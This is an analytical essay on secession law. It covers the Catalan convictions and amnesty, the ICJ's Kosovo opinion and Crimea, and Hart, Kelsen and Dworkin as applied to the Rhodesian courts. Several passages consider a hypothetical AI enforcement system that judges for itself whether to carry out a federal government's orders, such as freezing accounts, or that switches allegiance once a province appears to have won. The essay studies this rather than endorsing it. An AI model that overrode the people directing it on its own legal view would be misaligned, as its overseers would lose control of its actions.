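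The Catalan politicians fared much worse than the police. In October 2019 Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) convicted nine political and civic leaders of sedition in *Sentencia núm. 459/2019* (2019) and sentenced them to between nine and thirteen years in prison. Oriol Junqueras, Puigdemont's deputy, received the longest sentence. Puigdemont was not tried because he had fled to Belgium, and Spain does not try people in their absence for crimes this serious.

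The judges acquitted the defendants of rebellion, which is a graver crime than sedition and requires violence as a means of achieving independence. They found that the violence that occurred could not have achieved independence, and that the leaders knew this. Sedition required only a public and tumultuous uprising to stop officials or courts from applying the law. Calling an unauthorised referendum was not itself a crime, because the Spanish parliament had repealed that offence in 2005. Even if the vote was void, prosecutors therefore needed further acts, such as obstructing the police or spending public money, to convict anyone.

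Ara (2026), a Catalan newspaper, recounts a series of rulings in Puigdemont's favour by courts elsewhere in Europe. In 2018, for example, a German court refused to hand him over for rebellion, though it was willing to do so for misuse of public funds. The court was deciding whether his conduct would have been a comparable crime in Germany, so it had no reason to rule on whether the referendum was valid.

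Spanish politicians then reduced the punishment in stages. In June 2021 Pedro Sánchez's government pardoned the nine, who left prison but remained barred from public office. In December 2022 the Spanish parliament abolished sedition. The Supreme Court responded in February 2023 by replacing the sedition convictions with lesser ones, mainly for disobedience. Junqueras, Jordi Turull, Raül Romeva and Dolors Bassa, all former members of Puigdemont's government, stayed barred from office because the court kept their convictions for misusing public funds.

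The amnesty law of June 2024 covers acts connected with the independence movement between November 2011 and November 2023. In June 2025 the Constitutional Court upheld the core of the law by six votes to four, as reported in Spain in English's *Spain's Constitutional Court rejects PP's appeal and upholds Catalan amnesty law*.

### Two Spanish courts disagree

The Supreme Court refused to apply the amnesty to the leaders who had spent public money on the referendum. The law excludes people who misused public funds for personal financial benefit, and the judges reasoned that the leaders had benefited in this way because they pursued their political goals without spending their own money. This reading was strained, because almost any politician who misspends public money on a cause benefits in that sense, and the Spanish parliament had passed the law mainly for people like these leaders.

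The Supreme Court had also argued that the referendum might have harmed the European Union's finances. On 16 July 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, rejected this argument in a case from Spain's Court of Auditors, which was pursuing former officials over the cost of the referendum. The EU court's press release, *EU law does not preclude the Spanish amnesty law* (2026), explains that the mere possibility of lower national income after a secession does not establish harm to the EU budget. The court found that EU law allowed the amnesty, provided that Spanish judges could wait for the EU court's answer before applying the amnesty law's two-month deadline.

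On the remaining question, personal benefit, the Constitutional Court sided with Bassa by seven votes to five on 6 October 2026 (Catalan News, *Spain's Constitutional Court backs amnesty for Catalan leaders*, 2026). Two weeks later the Supreme Court applied the amnesty to her, Junqueras, Turull and Romeva, who can now stand for election again. In its order, the Supreme Court accused the Constitutional Court of "unnecessary grandiloquence" and of intruding on the Supreme Court's jurisdiction (Catalan News, *Supreme Court grants amnesty to independence leaders Junqueras, Turull, Romeva, and Bassa*, 2026). Manuel Marchena wrote the order, as he had the 2019 judgment (Araque Conde, *El Supremo aplica la amnistía a Junqueras, Romeva, Turull y Bassa*, 2026).

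On 23 November the Supreme Court closed the case against Puigdemont and two of his former ministers (Catalan News, *Amnesty for Puigdemont*, 2026). Pablo Llarena, the judge who had pursued Puigdemont for nine years, had acknowledged in October that the amnesty applied, though he disagreed with the Constitutional Court's arguments.

Marchena and Llarena thought the Constitutional Court was wrong, and Marchena's order accused it of exceeding its powers, but they complied. The Catalan parliament had thought the same of the court in 2017, and it passed a law to override the constitution that gave the court its authority. Legal argument didn't settle either dispute. The dispute between the two Spanish courts ended because the losing side still accepted that the Constitutional Court had the last word on the constitution.

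### Judges and experts outside Spain

The Catalan leaders also took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2019 the court dismissed a complaint from 76 people, including Puigdemont, about the Constitutional Court's suspension of a session of the Catalan parliament planned for 9 October 2017 (Spain in English's *Strasbourg rejects lawsuit against Catalan parliament suspension* (2019)).

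In November 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Spain had not violated the rights of Junqueras, Turull and the activist Jordi Sànchez by keeping them in prison before their trial, although voters had elected all three to the Catalan parliament in the meantime. Law and Pluralism's *Sanchez i Picanyol and Others v. Spain* explains that the judges accepted that the men might flee or reoffend, and found too little evidence of a hidden political motive. The UN Human Rights Committee was more critical. In August 2022, according to Ara, it found that Spain had breached the political rights of Junqueras, Turull and two other former ministers, chiefly by suspending them from elected office before any conviction.

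When the Strasbourg court ruled in 2025, it had not yet decided the leaders' complaints about the 2019 convictions themselves. A later judgment may help the leaders. Ara's *Strasbourg strikes down the 'environmental violence' invention* (2026) reports that the court rejected the conviction of a peaceful demonstrator for violence that others committed at a 2011 protest outside the Catalan parliament. Marchena had used the same idea of a violent atmosphere in the 2019 trial.

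A win in Strasbourg would mean that Spain had punished the leaders unfairly, but it would not make the referendum valid. The pardons, the repeal of sedition and the amnesty did not do so either. The 2017 judgment annulling the referendum law still stands, and the EU court's press office called the vote "unlawful" even when the court approved the amnesty. If Catalonia held the same referendum again without permission, it would also be void. The organisers could not be charged with sedition, which is no longer a crime, but the amnesty would not protect them from charges of disobedience or misuse of public funds.

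## What did the World Court decide about Kosovo, and what did it avoid?

The Catalan parliament claimed that international law gave its people a right to choose independence. The International Court of Justice, often called the World Court, could have said whether such a right exists in its July 2010 opinion on Kosovo. By ten votes to four, the judges found that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law. They did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to leave Serbia, whether it had become a state, or whether other countries could lawfully recognise it. Politicians have since cited the opinion to support claims that go well beyond what it decided.

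### Peoples and borders

International law protects a state's territorial integrity, which means other states must not seize its territory or break it up. The United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force to do either. The Charter also endorses the self-determination of peoples, as do the two UN covenants that the Catalan parliament cited, but none of these treaties defines a people. In its opinion on Quebec, the Supreme Court of Canada thought a people could be only part of a state's population, and it called the word's exact meaning "somewhat uncertain".

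The Canadian judges reconciled self-determination with territorial integrity by distinguishing two ways of exercising the right. A people normally exercises it internally, by pursuing its political, economic, social and cultural development within an existing state. External self-determination lets a people choose its own international status, including independence. The court considered three kinds of people that might have the external right:

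- peoples under colonial rule
- peoples under "alien subjugation, domination or exploitation" outside a colonial setting, for example under foreign military occupation
- peoples whose own state completely blocks them from exercising self-determination internally, for example by denying them meaningful access to government

Nobody now disputes that colonies have a right to secede, and Canada's Supreme Court thought that peoples under foreign domination clearly have one too. It was much less sure about peoples whose own state shuts them out of government. Their claim rests on remedial secession, the disputed doctrine that grave oppression gives a people a right to secede. The court wrote that it "remains unclear" whether this is established law. It did not have to decide, because Quebecers plainly had access to government and had held the office of prime minister for close to 40 of the previous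 50 years.

The main textual argument for remedial secession comes from the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states. Under that declaration, self-determination does not authorise anyone to break up a state that respects equal rights and has a government representing the whole people. Supporters infer that a state without such a government loses this protection. The inference is possible but not strong, because withholding permission in one situation does not necessarily grant it in every other.

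Judge Koroma, one of the dissenters in the Kosovo case, argued that the 1970 declaration puts territorial integrity above self-determination (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, 2010). But he ended his quotation from the declaration just before the condition about representative government that supporters of remedial secession rely on.

State practice doesn't help much either. The usual example is Bangladesh, which broke away from Pakistan in 1971 after mass killings by the Pakistani army. But India's army won the war, and the UN admitted Bangladesh only in 1974, after Pakistan had recognised it.

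An AI system could easily overstate the Canadian opinion on this point. In its summary, the court listed all three kinds of people together and wrote that they "are entitled" to external self-determination. The only sign of doubt is the phrase "at best" in the sentence before. A system that retrieved the summary without the earlier discussion would probably report a disputed doctrine as settled law.

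### How the question reached the court

Serbia ended Kosovo's autonomy around 1990. In 1998 and 1999, Serbian and Yugoslav forces fighting an Albanian insurgency drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks in 1999 without the Security Council's authorisation. The Council then adopted Resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under UN administration. An elected assembly and government, called the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government, gradually took over much of the daily administration under UN supervision.

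In March 2007 the UN's envoy, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, reported that independence was the only option for a stable and economically viable Kosovo. He urged the Security Council to endorse his plan, but it never did. On 17 February 2008, 109 of the 120 members of Kosovo's Assembly declared independence, while the ten Serb members stayed away.

Even a lawyer who accepts remedial secession could doubt that it still applied when Kosovo declared independence in 2008. The worst oppression had ended in 1999, and Serbia had not governed Kosovo for almost nine years. Supporters of Kosovo's claim answer that a people need not wait for its former oppressor to return before seceding. Nobody has settled how recent the oppression must be.

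The General Assembly asked the court whether the declaration of independence "by the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government of Kosovo" was "in accordance with international law". Serbia had drafted the question, and the Assembly approved it by 77 votes to 6, with 74 abstentions (Bennouna, 2010, *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna*). Judge Bennouna thought the court should have refused to answer. The Security Council, which had been responsible for Kosovo since 1999, had not asked for advice, and both sides had announced in advance that the opinion would not change their positions. The court decided by nine votes to five to answer.

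### No rule against declaring independence

The court took the question to be only whether applicable international law prohibited the declaration. It noted that the Canadian judges had faced a different question, about a right to "effect" secession. On its narrower reading, it did not need to decide whether Kosovo was entitled to declare independence, or whether parts of states are ever entitled to break away.

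The court first looked at what states had done since the eighteenth century. Many groups had declared independence against fierce opposition, and only some had gained a state, but the court found no sign that states regarded the act of declaring as a breach of international law. Several governments argued that the principle of territorial integrity implied a ban on such declarations. The court replied that this principle applies only between states, so it binds other states but not a group inside Serbia.

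The Security Council had condemned some earlier declarations of independence, including those of Southern Rhodesia in 1965, northern Cyprus in 1983 and the Bosnian Serbs' Republika Srpska in the early 1990s. The court said these were illegal because they were connected with an unlawful use of force or other very serious breaches of international law. It therefore did not infer a general ban from the Council's resolutions, and concluded that general international law "contains no applicable prohibition of declarations of independence".

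This finding may be less important than it sounds, because a claim can be lawful to make without being valid. Skotnikov (2010), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Skotnikov*, called the finding misleading, because a declaration does not create a state and general international law has no reason to regulate it. Yusuf (2010), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, agreed that international law does not regulate declarations as such, but thought it may be concerned with the claims people make in them and the processes that follow.

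The court acknowledged that the participating governments held "radically different views" on whether a people can separate from an existing state outside the colonial context. The governments also disagreed about remedial secession and whether Kosovo would qualify for it. The judges said these debates concerned "the right to separate from a State" and were "beyond the scope of the question". They also saw no need to decide "whether or not the declaration has led to the creation of a State".

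### Who made the declaration

The court also had to consider rules specific to Kosovo. In Resolution 1244, the Security Council had reaffirmed the territorial integrity of Yugoslavia, which Serbia later succeeded, and provided for Kosovo's "substantial autonomy" within Yugoslavia while a political process determined its future. The UN mission had then issued a Constitutional Framework that gave the Provisional Institutions limited powers, which did not include declaring independence. The court agreed that the resolution and the framework were still in force and part of international law. If the Assembly had acted as one of the Provisional Institutions, it would have been hard to find the declaration lawful.

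The majority concluded that the signatories of Kosovo's declaration of independence had not acted as an institution of the UN's interim system. It said they had "acted together in their capacity as representatives of the people of Kosovo", so the limits in that system's framework did not apply to them. The majority relied partly on the text, in which the signatories called themselves the people's democratically elected leaders, and partly on the procedure. Kosovo's president signed although he was not a member of the Assembly, and nobody sent the text to the head of the UN mission for publication. The head of the mission did not annul the declaration, though his predecessors had objected to earlier moves towards independence.

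The judges then had to decide whether Resolution 1244 barred Kosovo's leaders from declaring independence. They found that the Council had set up an interim administration without fixing Kosovo's final status. In a resolution on Cyprus adopted the same month, by contrast, the Council had specified what a final settlement must contain. The judges also found that the Council had addressed its demands mainly to UN members and bodies, and had not forbidden Kosovo's leaders to declare independence.

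The finding about the declaration's authors drew the most criticism. Tomka (2010), in *Declaration of Judge Tomka, Vice President*, accused the majority of adjusting the question to get its answer, and he had plenty of evidence. Kosovo's prime minister, Hashim Thaçi, had told the Assembly's members that he was calling the session under the Constitutional Framework. The next day, the UN Secretary-General informed the Security Council that the Assembly had adopted the declaration. The majority wrote that the Albanian original never mentions the Assembly, but Tomka found that the members had signed it under the words "Deputies of the Kosovo Assembly".

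The dissenters probably had the better argument on the facts. The majority's strongest evidence is that the head of the UN mission stayed silent, but he may have done so for political reasons. Koroma warned that any group could now escape rules made for it by claiming to act under another name, and that the opinion would become an "instruction manual" for secessionists. Skotnikov complained that the majority had not explained the difference between acting outside a legal order and violating it.

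The dissenters' reading of Resolution 1244 is easier to question. Skotnikov argued that the resolution bound Kosovo's Albanian leaders, quoting Britain's representative, who told the Council in 1999 that it "applies also in full to the Kosovo Albanians". He also cited principles that six governments had agreed in 2005, under which any unilateral solution "would be unacceptable". But five of the six recognised Kosovo soon after the declaration, so they evidently did not feel bound by the principles once talks had failed. *Kosovo Advisory Opinion Conflict Resolution and Precedent* says it is hard to deny that the UN confirmed Serbia's claim to sovereignty in the resolution. That may be right, but the Council could confirm the claim and still leave open how the dispute would end.

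Eleven of the fourteen judges voted in line with whether their own country had recognised Kosovo by then. The other three were the judges from Mexico and Brazil, who voted with the majority although their countries had not recognised Kosovo, and Judge Koroma, who voted against it although Sierra Leone, his country, had. This pattern gives each side an easy reason to discount the result, but it does not show that the judges followed their governments, since a judge and a government from the same country may share a view of the law.

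### "Not illegal" and "legal"

Judge Simma voted with the majority but argued in *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010) that its method was out of date. The court was asked whether Kosovo's declaration of independence accorded with international law, and it treated the absence of a ban as enough. This approach goes back to the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the court's predecessor held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Simma objected that international law may merely tolerate an act it does not prohibit, or it may permit the act or even regard it as desirable. He wrote that a tolerated act is "not illegal" but not necessarily "legal".

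He also thought the law could be deliberately neutral about an act. This differs from the law being unclear, because a court that finds the law neutral has answered the legal question. In his view, the majority had closed off this inquiry. The court would have given the same answer even if Kosovo had had a well-established right to declare independence.

Judge Bernardo Sepúlveda-Amor made a related complaint in a separate opinion published by the ICJ (2010). He also voted to answer the request, but he thought self-determination, remedial secession and the effect of recognition all fell within the court's advisory role.

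The court's defenders reply that judges should answer only the question they were asked. The court observed that when UN bodies had wanted advice on the legal consequences of an act, they had asked for it expressly. The General Assembly could have asked whether Kosovo had a right to secede, but Serbia, which wrote the question, chose not to. A ruling on remedial secession would also have affected separatist disputes on several continents, and the judges might well have split over it. Even Simma, who wanted a fuller answer, declined to examine the arguments at length himself.

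This defence is convincing about the right to secede. It is harder to reconcile with the finding on who issued the declaration, because there the majority did not accept the General Assembly's wording of the question. The judges explained that the Assembly could not have meant to settle in advance a point that might decide the answer. That is reasonable, but having rethought one part of the question, the court had less excuse for reading the rest as narrowly as it could.

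The narrow answer may have had a practical advantage. In September 2010, with support from both Serbia and the EU, the General Assembly adopted a resolution that acknowledged the opinion and welcomed EU-led talks between Serbia and Kosovo. Serbia would probably have found it harder to join those talks if the court had ruled that Kosovo had a right to leave.

### Who recognises Kosovo

Muharremi, in *A Note on the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Kosovo*, writes that the public widely took the opinion as an endorsement of Kosovo's independence and a precedent for others. Not all governments took it that way. Sixteen years later they are still divided, and the two sides disagree about how many governments are on each side.

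Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, thanked 107 states at the UN in September 2026 for not recognising Kosovo, according to Top24's *Vuçiç në OKB* (2026). If all 107 are UN members, then 86 of the UN's 193 members recognise it. Kosovo's government claims well over a hundred recognitions. Much of the gap comes from countries that Serbia says have withdrawn their recognition but Kosovo still counts. An AI system that treated recognition by most of the world as a test of lawful secession would get a different answer from each government's list.

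Few countries have recognised Kosovo recently. Kenya, Sudan, Syria and the Bahamas did so in 2025, and Morina (2026) reported in *Politika e Jashtme* in November 2026 that no others had done so so far that year. Five EU members still refuse: Spain, Cyprus, Greece, Romania and Slovakia. Genita C (2026) points out in *Çfarë po bën Kosova për t’ia ndryshuar mendjen pesëshes së BE-së?* that all but Cyprus are in NATO, and that both organisations need every member's agreement to admit a new one.

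States often have their own reasons for recognising Kosovo or not. Spain has Catalonia to consider, and Cyprus has the breakaway north of the island. Ukraine does not recognise Kosovo either, and the experts Baftiu interviewed in *A po bëhet mosnjohja e Kosovës aset diplomatik i Ukrainës?* link its position partly to interests it shares with Serbia. The number of recognitions therefore shows how governments have chosen to deal with Kosovo, but is only indirect evidence of what they believe the law to be.

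Many of the governments that recognised Kosovo called it a special case to prevent its use as a precedent. Hrnjaz (2020) doubts that this will work. He finds that Kosovo did not lead states to change the formal law on remedial secession, but thinks it may change how they respond to other secessions.

### Russia's use of the opinion in Crimea

On 11 March 2014, with Russian troops in control of the peninsula, Crimea's parliament declared independence from Ukraine and cited the Kosovo opinion. Crimea held a hurried referendum five days later. Russia then recognised Crimea as a state and signed a treaty to annex it on 18 March. In his speech that day, Vladimir Putin quoted the court's finding that general international law does not prohibit declarations of independence. He also quoted the United States, which had told the court in 2009 that such declarations often break domestic law without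 breaking international law.

Both quotations were broadly fair, and Western governments that had welcomed the opinion could not easily disown them. But the court had made an exception for declarations connected with an unlawful use of force, and Crimea's declaration fell within it. The court had also said nothing in favour of annexation. Even if Crimea's declaration had been lawful, Russia would have needed a legal basis for taking territory from a neighbour whose borders it had promised to respect. On 27 March the UN General Assembly declared by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, that the referendum had no validity.

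Russia's argument is weaker still because it told the court in 2009 that Kosovo's declaration was unlawful. It argued that, outside colonial cases, a people could secede without consent only in "truly extreme circumstances", such as an armed attack by its own state that threatened the people's existence. Ukraine had made no such attack on the people of Crimea.

Russia has a fair point that Kosovo might never have declared independence if NATO had not driven Serbian forces out in 1999, in a war the Security Council had not authorised. The court did not discuss whether the bombing was lawful or whether it tainted the declaration. The best reply is that almost nine years of UN administration, which Yugoslavia had accepted, separated the bombing from the declaration, and that no NATO country annexed Kosovo. In Crimea, Russian soldiers were on the streets when the parliament voted. That makes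 the two cases different, but the court did not say how much time or what kind of administration is enough to separate a declaration from an earlier use of force.

Putin later stretched the opinion further. In April 2022, defending Russia's recognition of two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine, he told the UN Secretary-General that under the court's decision a territory exercising self-determination does not have to ask its central government for permission. The court had expressly declined to rule on self-determination. An AI system that learned about the opinion from political speeches would learn Putin's version as well as accurate ones.

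### What an enforcement AI could infer

Suppose the federal government in the hypothetical case orders its system to freeze the province's accounts on the grounds that the declaration of independence violates international law. The system would have good reason to reject that claim if no foreign army is involved and no Security Council resolution applies. But it could not conclude that the freeze is unlawful. The federal constitution may still make the declaration void, and the court did not say that a state must tolerate a declaration merely because international law does not forbid it.

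The opinion is therefore little help with the instruction "do not use force against a member that lawfully leaves". If the drafters meant a member with a legal right to leave, the system needs the ruling on secession that the court declined to give. The system also could not use the opinion to decide whether the province is now a state.

The court's finding about who issued the declaration would cause trouble in practice. An AI system might check whether a provincial parliament has the power to declare independence. After reading the opinion, the province's lawyers could advise the same deputies to meet in the same chamber and sign as representatives of the people rather than as the parliament. The system should not treat that as a way around the federal constitution, but it would need to know that the finding is narrow, because the court was interpreting a UN regime that existed only in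 Kosovo.

A developer who wanted the system to respect remedial secession would need it to judge whether the government giving it orders has oppressed the people who want to leave. That government would also control much of the evidence, such as police files and prison records.

The court's exception for unlawful force depends on facts, which may be easier to settle than a contested right, but in Crimea the facts were still disputed when Russia annexed the territory. In early March 2014 Putin said the armed men in unmarked uniforms were local self-defence groups, and he acknowledged the role of Russian soldiers only in April, a month after the annexation.

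## Why does better legal reasoning not end the disagreement?

Some legal disputes end when a higher court reviews them. Judges in Alberta doubted each other's reading of a short provision in the Citizen Initiative Act, but they all accepted that an appeal could settle it. The Catalan parliament, by contrast, understood the Constitutional Court's ruling but denied that the court had final authority.

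Suppose the federal constitutional court and a new provincial supreme court both rule on the province's declaration of independence. The federal judges start from the rule that the federal constitution is supreme in the province. They find no power to secede in that constitution and hold the declaration void. The provincial judges start from the rule that the provincial parliament is supreme, find that it followed its own procedure, and hold the declaration valid. Neither court has reasoned badly, but they disagree about the starting rule, and neither can prove its rule from a legal text without assuming that the text has authority.

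Legal philosophers disagree about where such starting rules come from. H. L. A. Hart looked for them in what officials do, and Hans Kelsen thought lawyers had to presuppose them. Ronald Dworkin thought that even a dispute this deep usually has a right answer.

### Hart and the practice of officials

In "The Foundations of a Legal System", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart asked why an Oxfordshire by-law is valid. A minister's order authorised the by-law, a statute authorised the order, and the statute is valid because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. The chain stops at this last rule, which Hart called the rule of recognition. He argued that it is neither valid nor invalid, and that it exists because judges and other officials use it to identify the law. He compared asking whether it is valid with asking whether the metre bar in Paris, then the standard for all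 measurement in metres, was itself correct.

On this account, a legal system exists if people generally obey its rules and its officials share one test for identifying those rules. The test can be unclear in some cases. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the next chapter, Hart considered it settled that the British Parliament could not protect a law from repeal by a later Parliament. But he thought it unsettled whether Parliament could require future laws on some subject to be approved by referendum as well as by Parliament. On such a point there may be "no answer—only answers", until someone makes a choice and others come to accept that person's authority. Often, a lawyer can usefully offer only a guarded prediction of what the courts will do.

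Hart's example of divided officials comes from South Africa in the 1950s. Parliament had tried to take voters of mixed race off the common electoral roll without the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, and the courts struck the law down. Parliament then created a special court to hear appeals from such rulings. The special court reversed the ruling, and the ordinary courts declared the special court's decisions void. Hart thought this could have gone on endlessly while everyone continued to apply the ordinary law. Legal argument did not end the dispute. It stopped because the government gave up on the special court, and the government later got its two-thirds majority by enlarging the Senate.

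Hart also considered colonies that break away. The parent country's courts may insist that its parliament can still make law for the colony after the colony's own officials have stopped accepting this. There are then in fact two legal systems, although under the parent country's law there is only one. Hart saw no contradiction, because saying there are two describes what officials do, while saying there is one applies a rule of the parent country's law. An AI system that reasoned as Hart did could accurately report that the province's declaration is void in federal law and that provincial officials have stopped applying federal law, but these two findings would not determine whether it should close the road.

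Dworkin's main objection, in *Law's Empire* (1986), was that when officials are divided over the test for what counts as law, judges on each side still claim to be right about what the law already is. If law were only what officials agree to treat as law, there would be no existing law in those cases for either side to be right about. Canada's judges, for example, described the duty to negotiate with Quebec as an existing obligation, though no text or earlier ruling had stated it. Hart could reply that judges in such cases make new law while speaking as if they had found it. That is a plausible description of the Canadian opinion, but it means the judges were wrong about what they were doing.

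### Kelsen and the successful revolution

Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, began by asking how an ordinary event comes to count as law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* uses the example of California's legislature, where people gather and vote on a document. Their votes make law only because other rules, ultimately the constitution, give the votes that meaning. The constitution must also get its authority from something, which Kelsen called the basic norm in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*. Lawyers presuppose this norm when they treat the making of a constitution as an act that creates law. Roughly, it requires people to obey the first constitution. Nobody enacted it, so a machine judge could not find it in a legal database, and someone would have to tell the system which basic norm to presuppose.

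Kelsen thought lawyers presuppose a basic norm only for a legal order that people by and large obey, so a revolution can replace that norm. If the rebels fail, the old order continues and their constitution is evidence of treason. If they succeed, lawyers presuppose a new basic norm, and the same constitution becomes the foundation of the law. Old statutes on theft or marriage may stay in force unchanged, but their authority now comes from the new constitution.

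Hart thought Kelsen's basic norm was redundant, because once officials actually use a constitution to identify the law, a further rule that people should obey the constitution adds nothing. A more serious objection is that Kelsen's account gives judges a reason to approve a coup as soon as it appears to have worked. In October 1958 Pakistan's president annulled the constitution, and twenty days later the country's Supreme Court upheld the new order in *The State v. Dosso*. Chief Justice Munir drew on Kelsen and called "the efficacy of the change" the essential condition. The general in charge of martial law forced the president out that same night. The court overruled *Dosso* in 1972. Kelsen, however, was describing what lawyers presuppose after a revolution, not advising judges to help one succeed.

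An AI system that applied his account mechanically would have the same weakness. It would serve the union until the province seemed to have won, perhaps on twenty days' evidence, and then serve the province.

### Dworkin and the right answer

Dworkin, an American philosopher, argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that law contains principles as well as rules. His best-known example is an 1889 case in which New York judges refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the judges relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

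Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with unlimited skill and patience, to explain how principles decide hard cases. Hercules looks for the theory that best justifies the law as a whole. The theory must fit the constitution, the statutes and most past decisions, and if several theories fit well enough, he chooses the one that is morally best. Dworkin thought this method almost always yields one right answer, even if no judge can prove it to everyone's satisfaction.

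If Dworkin was right that hard cases have correct answers, the disagreements over secession show only that the answers are hard to find. Mathematicians can disagree about a conjecture for a century, and that is no reason to think it is neither true nor false. The Canadian court's unanimous opinion is decent evidence for his view, since nine judges reached the same answer from principles that no clause set out. His view is also the most encouraging one for the prospect of a machine judge. A system that could read every relevant case and test many theories against them would be closer to Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, than any human court, and disagreement among human courts would not by itself be a reason for it to stop looking for the answer.

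Critics of Dworkin argue that two theories may fit the law equally well and rest on values that can't be measured on a common scale, such as stability and consent. Dworkin thought such ties would be very rare in a developed legal system. Secession raises a harder problem, because Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, interprets the law of a particular political community, and the parties disagree about which community that is. He will probably reach one answer if he has to fit the federation's constitution and precedents, and he may reach another if he has to fit the province's history as a separate people.

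Dworkin could answer that political morality also determines which community has a claim on the people in the disputed territory. Perhaps it does, but then the system needs a moral theory of secession before it can start its legal reasoning. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with a set of values. An AI version of Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, would weaken that distinction because it would have to rely on contested values to determine what the law is. The losing side would have no more reason to accept its answer than a ruling from the other side's court.

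### Rhodesia's judges have to choose

Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony whose white minority controlled its parliament. On 11 November 1965 its prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence and issued a new constitution. The British governor announced that Smith and his ministers no longer held office. He told people not to further the aims of the illegal authorities, but also told judges, soldiers, police and civil servants to "carry on with their normal tasks". Within a week, Britain had declared that it was still responsible for the colony. An Order in Council, which is legislation made in the Queen's name, took away the Rhodesian parliament's power to make laws.

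Daniel Madzimbamuto, an African nationalist, was already in prison. The justice minister, Desmond Lardner-Burke, had ordered his detention without trial on 6 November 1965. The emergency powers he used were lawful then but expired on 4 February 1966. Smith's government renewed the emergency under its own constitution, and Madzimbamuto's wife went to court. The judges, who held their posts under the 1961 constitution that Smith claimed to have replaced, had to decide whether his government could lawfully keep anyone in prison.

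| Judges | Was Smith's government lawful? | Could it make valid emergency regulations? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Goldin, High Court, 1966 | No | Yes, from necessity |
| Beadle and Jarvis, on appeal, January 1968 | Not yet, though it was in control | Yes, within the limits of the 1961 constitution |
| Quénet and Macdonald, on appeal | Yes, inside Rhodesia | Yes |
| Fieldsend, on appeal | No | Yes, from necessity and under strict conditions |
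| Privy Council majority of four, July 1968 | No | No |
| Lord Pearce, dissenting in the Privy Council | No | Yes, from necessity and under strict conditions |

The appeal judges in Rhodesia found Madzimbamuto's detention order flawed because it relied on a regulation that was too broad. The minister immediately signed a new order under an older regulation, and Madzimbamuto never left custody.

His wife then appealed to the Privy Council in London, the colony's highest court under the 1961 constitution. Lord Reid, for the majority, accepted that a revolution can create law. He did not disagree with the results in Pakistan and Uganda, where courts had upheld new constitutions after coups, but the new rulers there had no rival. Britain was still trying to regain Rhodesia, and it was "impossible to predict with certainty" whether it would succeed. He thought a court could not call both governments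 lawful while they were contending for power.

The Rhodesian judges had also relied on necessity, the idea that courts may uphold some acts of an unlawful government to prevent chaos. They cited *Texas v. White*, which had treated marriages and property sales under the Confederacy as generally valid. Lord Reid answered that the American judges were dealing with the aftermath of a war, and that Congress had passed no law like the Order in Council. In his view, only the British Parliament could decide whether keeping order in Rhodesia required anyone to obey Smith's laws.

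Lord Pearce would have upheld acts that were needed for the ordinary running of the country, did not impair people's rights under the 1961 constitution and did not help the rebellion. He pointed out that Britain had left the judges in their posts and let Smith's government pay them. In 1967 Britain had also appointed Quénet acting chief justice, a few months before he held that Smith's government was lawful inside Rhodesia.

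Hahlo, in *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution*, calls the majority's logic unassailable but its judgment "meaningless in terms of realities". He has a point, because Britain had used none of its new powers to make laws for the colony's peace and good government. But Lord Pearce's test also had a troubling result, because he upheld a nationalist's detention without trial as part of the ordinary running of the country, although locking up opponents is one of the main ways a rebel government stays in power.

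The ruling reached Rhodesia within days. Press' *Rhodesian Judges In A Dilemma* (1968) reported that the High Court had suspended all criminal proceedings until it decided the case of 32 Africans accused of terrorism, whose trial raised the same issue. In *R. v. Ndhlovu*, the Rhodesian appeal judges then held that Smith's constitution was the only valid one and that the Privy Council's decisions no longer bound them. They reasoned that after London's ruling, no judge could keep sitting under the 1961 constitution without acquiescing in breaches of the Order in Council. They could resign or accept the new government as lawful, and they thought it better to stay. Fieldsend had resigned on grounds of conscience, and another judge, Young, then resigned too.

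Hahlo argues that courts in the breakaway territory, the parent country and a neutral country may each have to answer differently. A judge inside the territory, in his view, must apply the law that is actually in force or leave. He quotes the American chief justice Roger Taney, who wrote that a state court that found its own government had been displaced "would cease to be a court". Hahlo also found it hard to imagine a British court refusing to recognise a Rhodesian divorce because Smith's government had appointed the judge. But an English court soon refused to recognise one for that reason in *Adams v. Adams*, according to the case comment *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"*.

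### Effectivity and the date of the question

Smith's government tested effectivity, the legal recognition that lasting control can bring, and showed that control is not enough by itself. It ran Rhodesia for about thirteen years, but no country ever recognised it. The UN Security Council had told states not to, because the declaration of independence entrenched the rule of a racial minority. The colony returned to British control in December 1979 and became independent as Zimbabwe four months later.

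The Supreme Court of Canada considered effectivity because the lawyer arguing against the federal government had relied on it. He argued that even if Quebec had no right to leave, other states would recognise it once it controlled its territory. The judges agreed that a secession that succeeded "in the streets" might create a new state, but said that later recognition would not mean the province had a right to leave when it did.

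The judges tested this against their own 1985 ruling that nearly a century of Manitoba's statutes were invalid because the province had enacted them only in English. To avoid chaos, the court had kept the statutes in force while the province translated them. The lawyer saw a parallel, since the law adapts to facts in both situations. The judges replied that they had never called Manitoba's laws constitutional and had only delayed the consequences of finding them unconstitutional.

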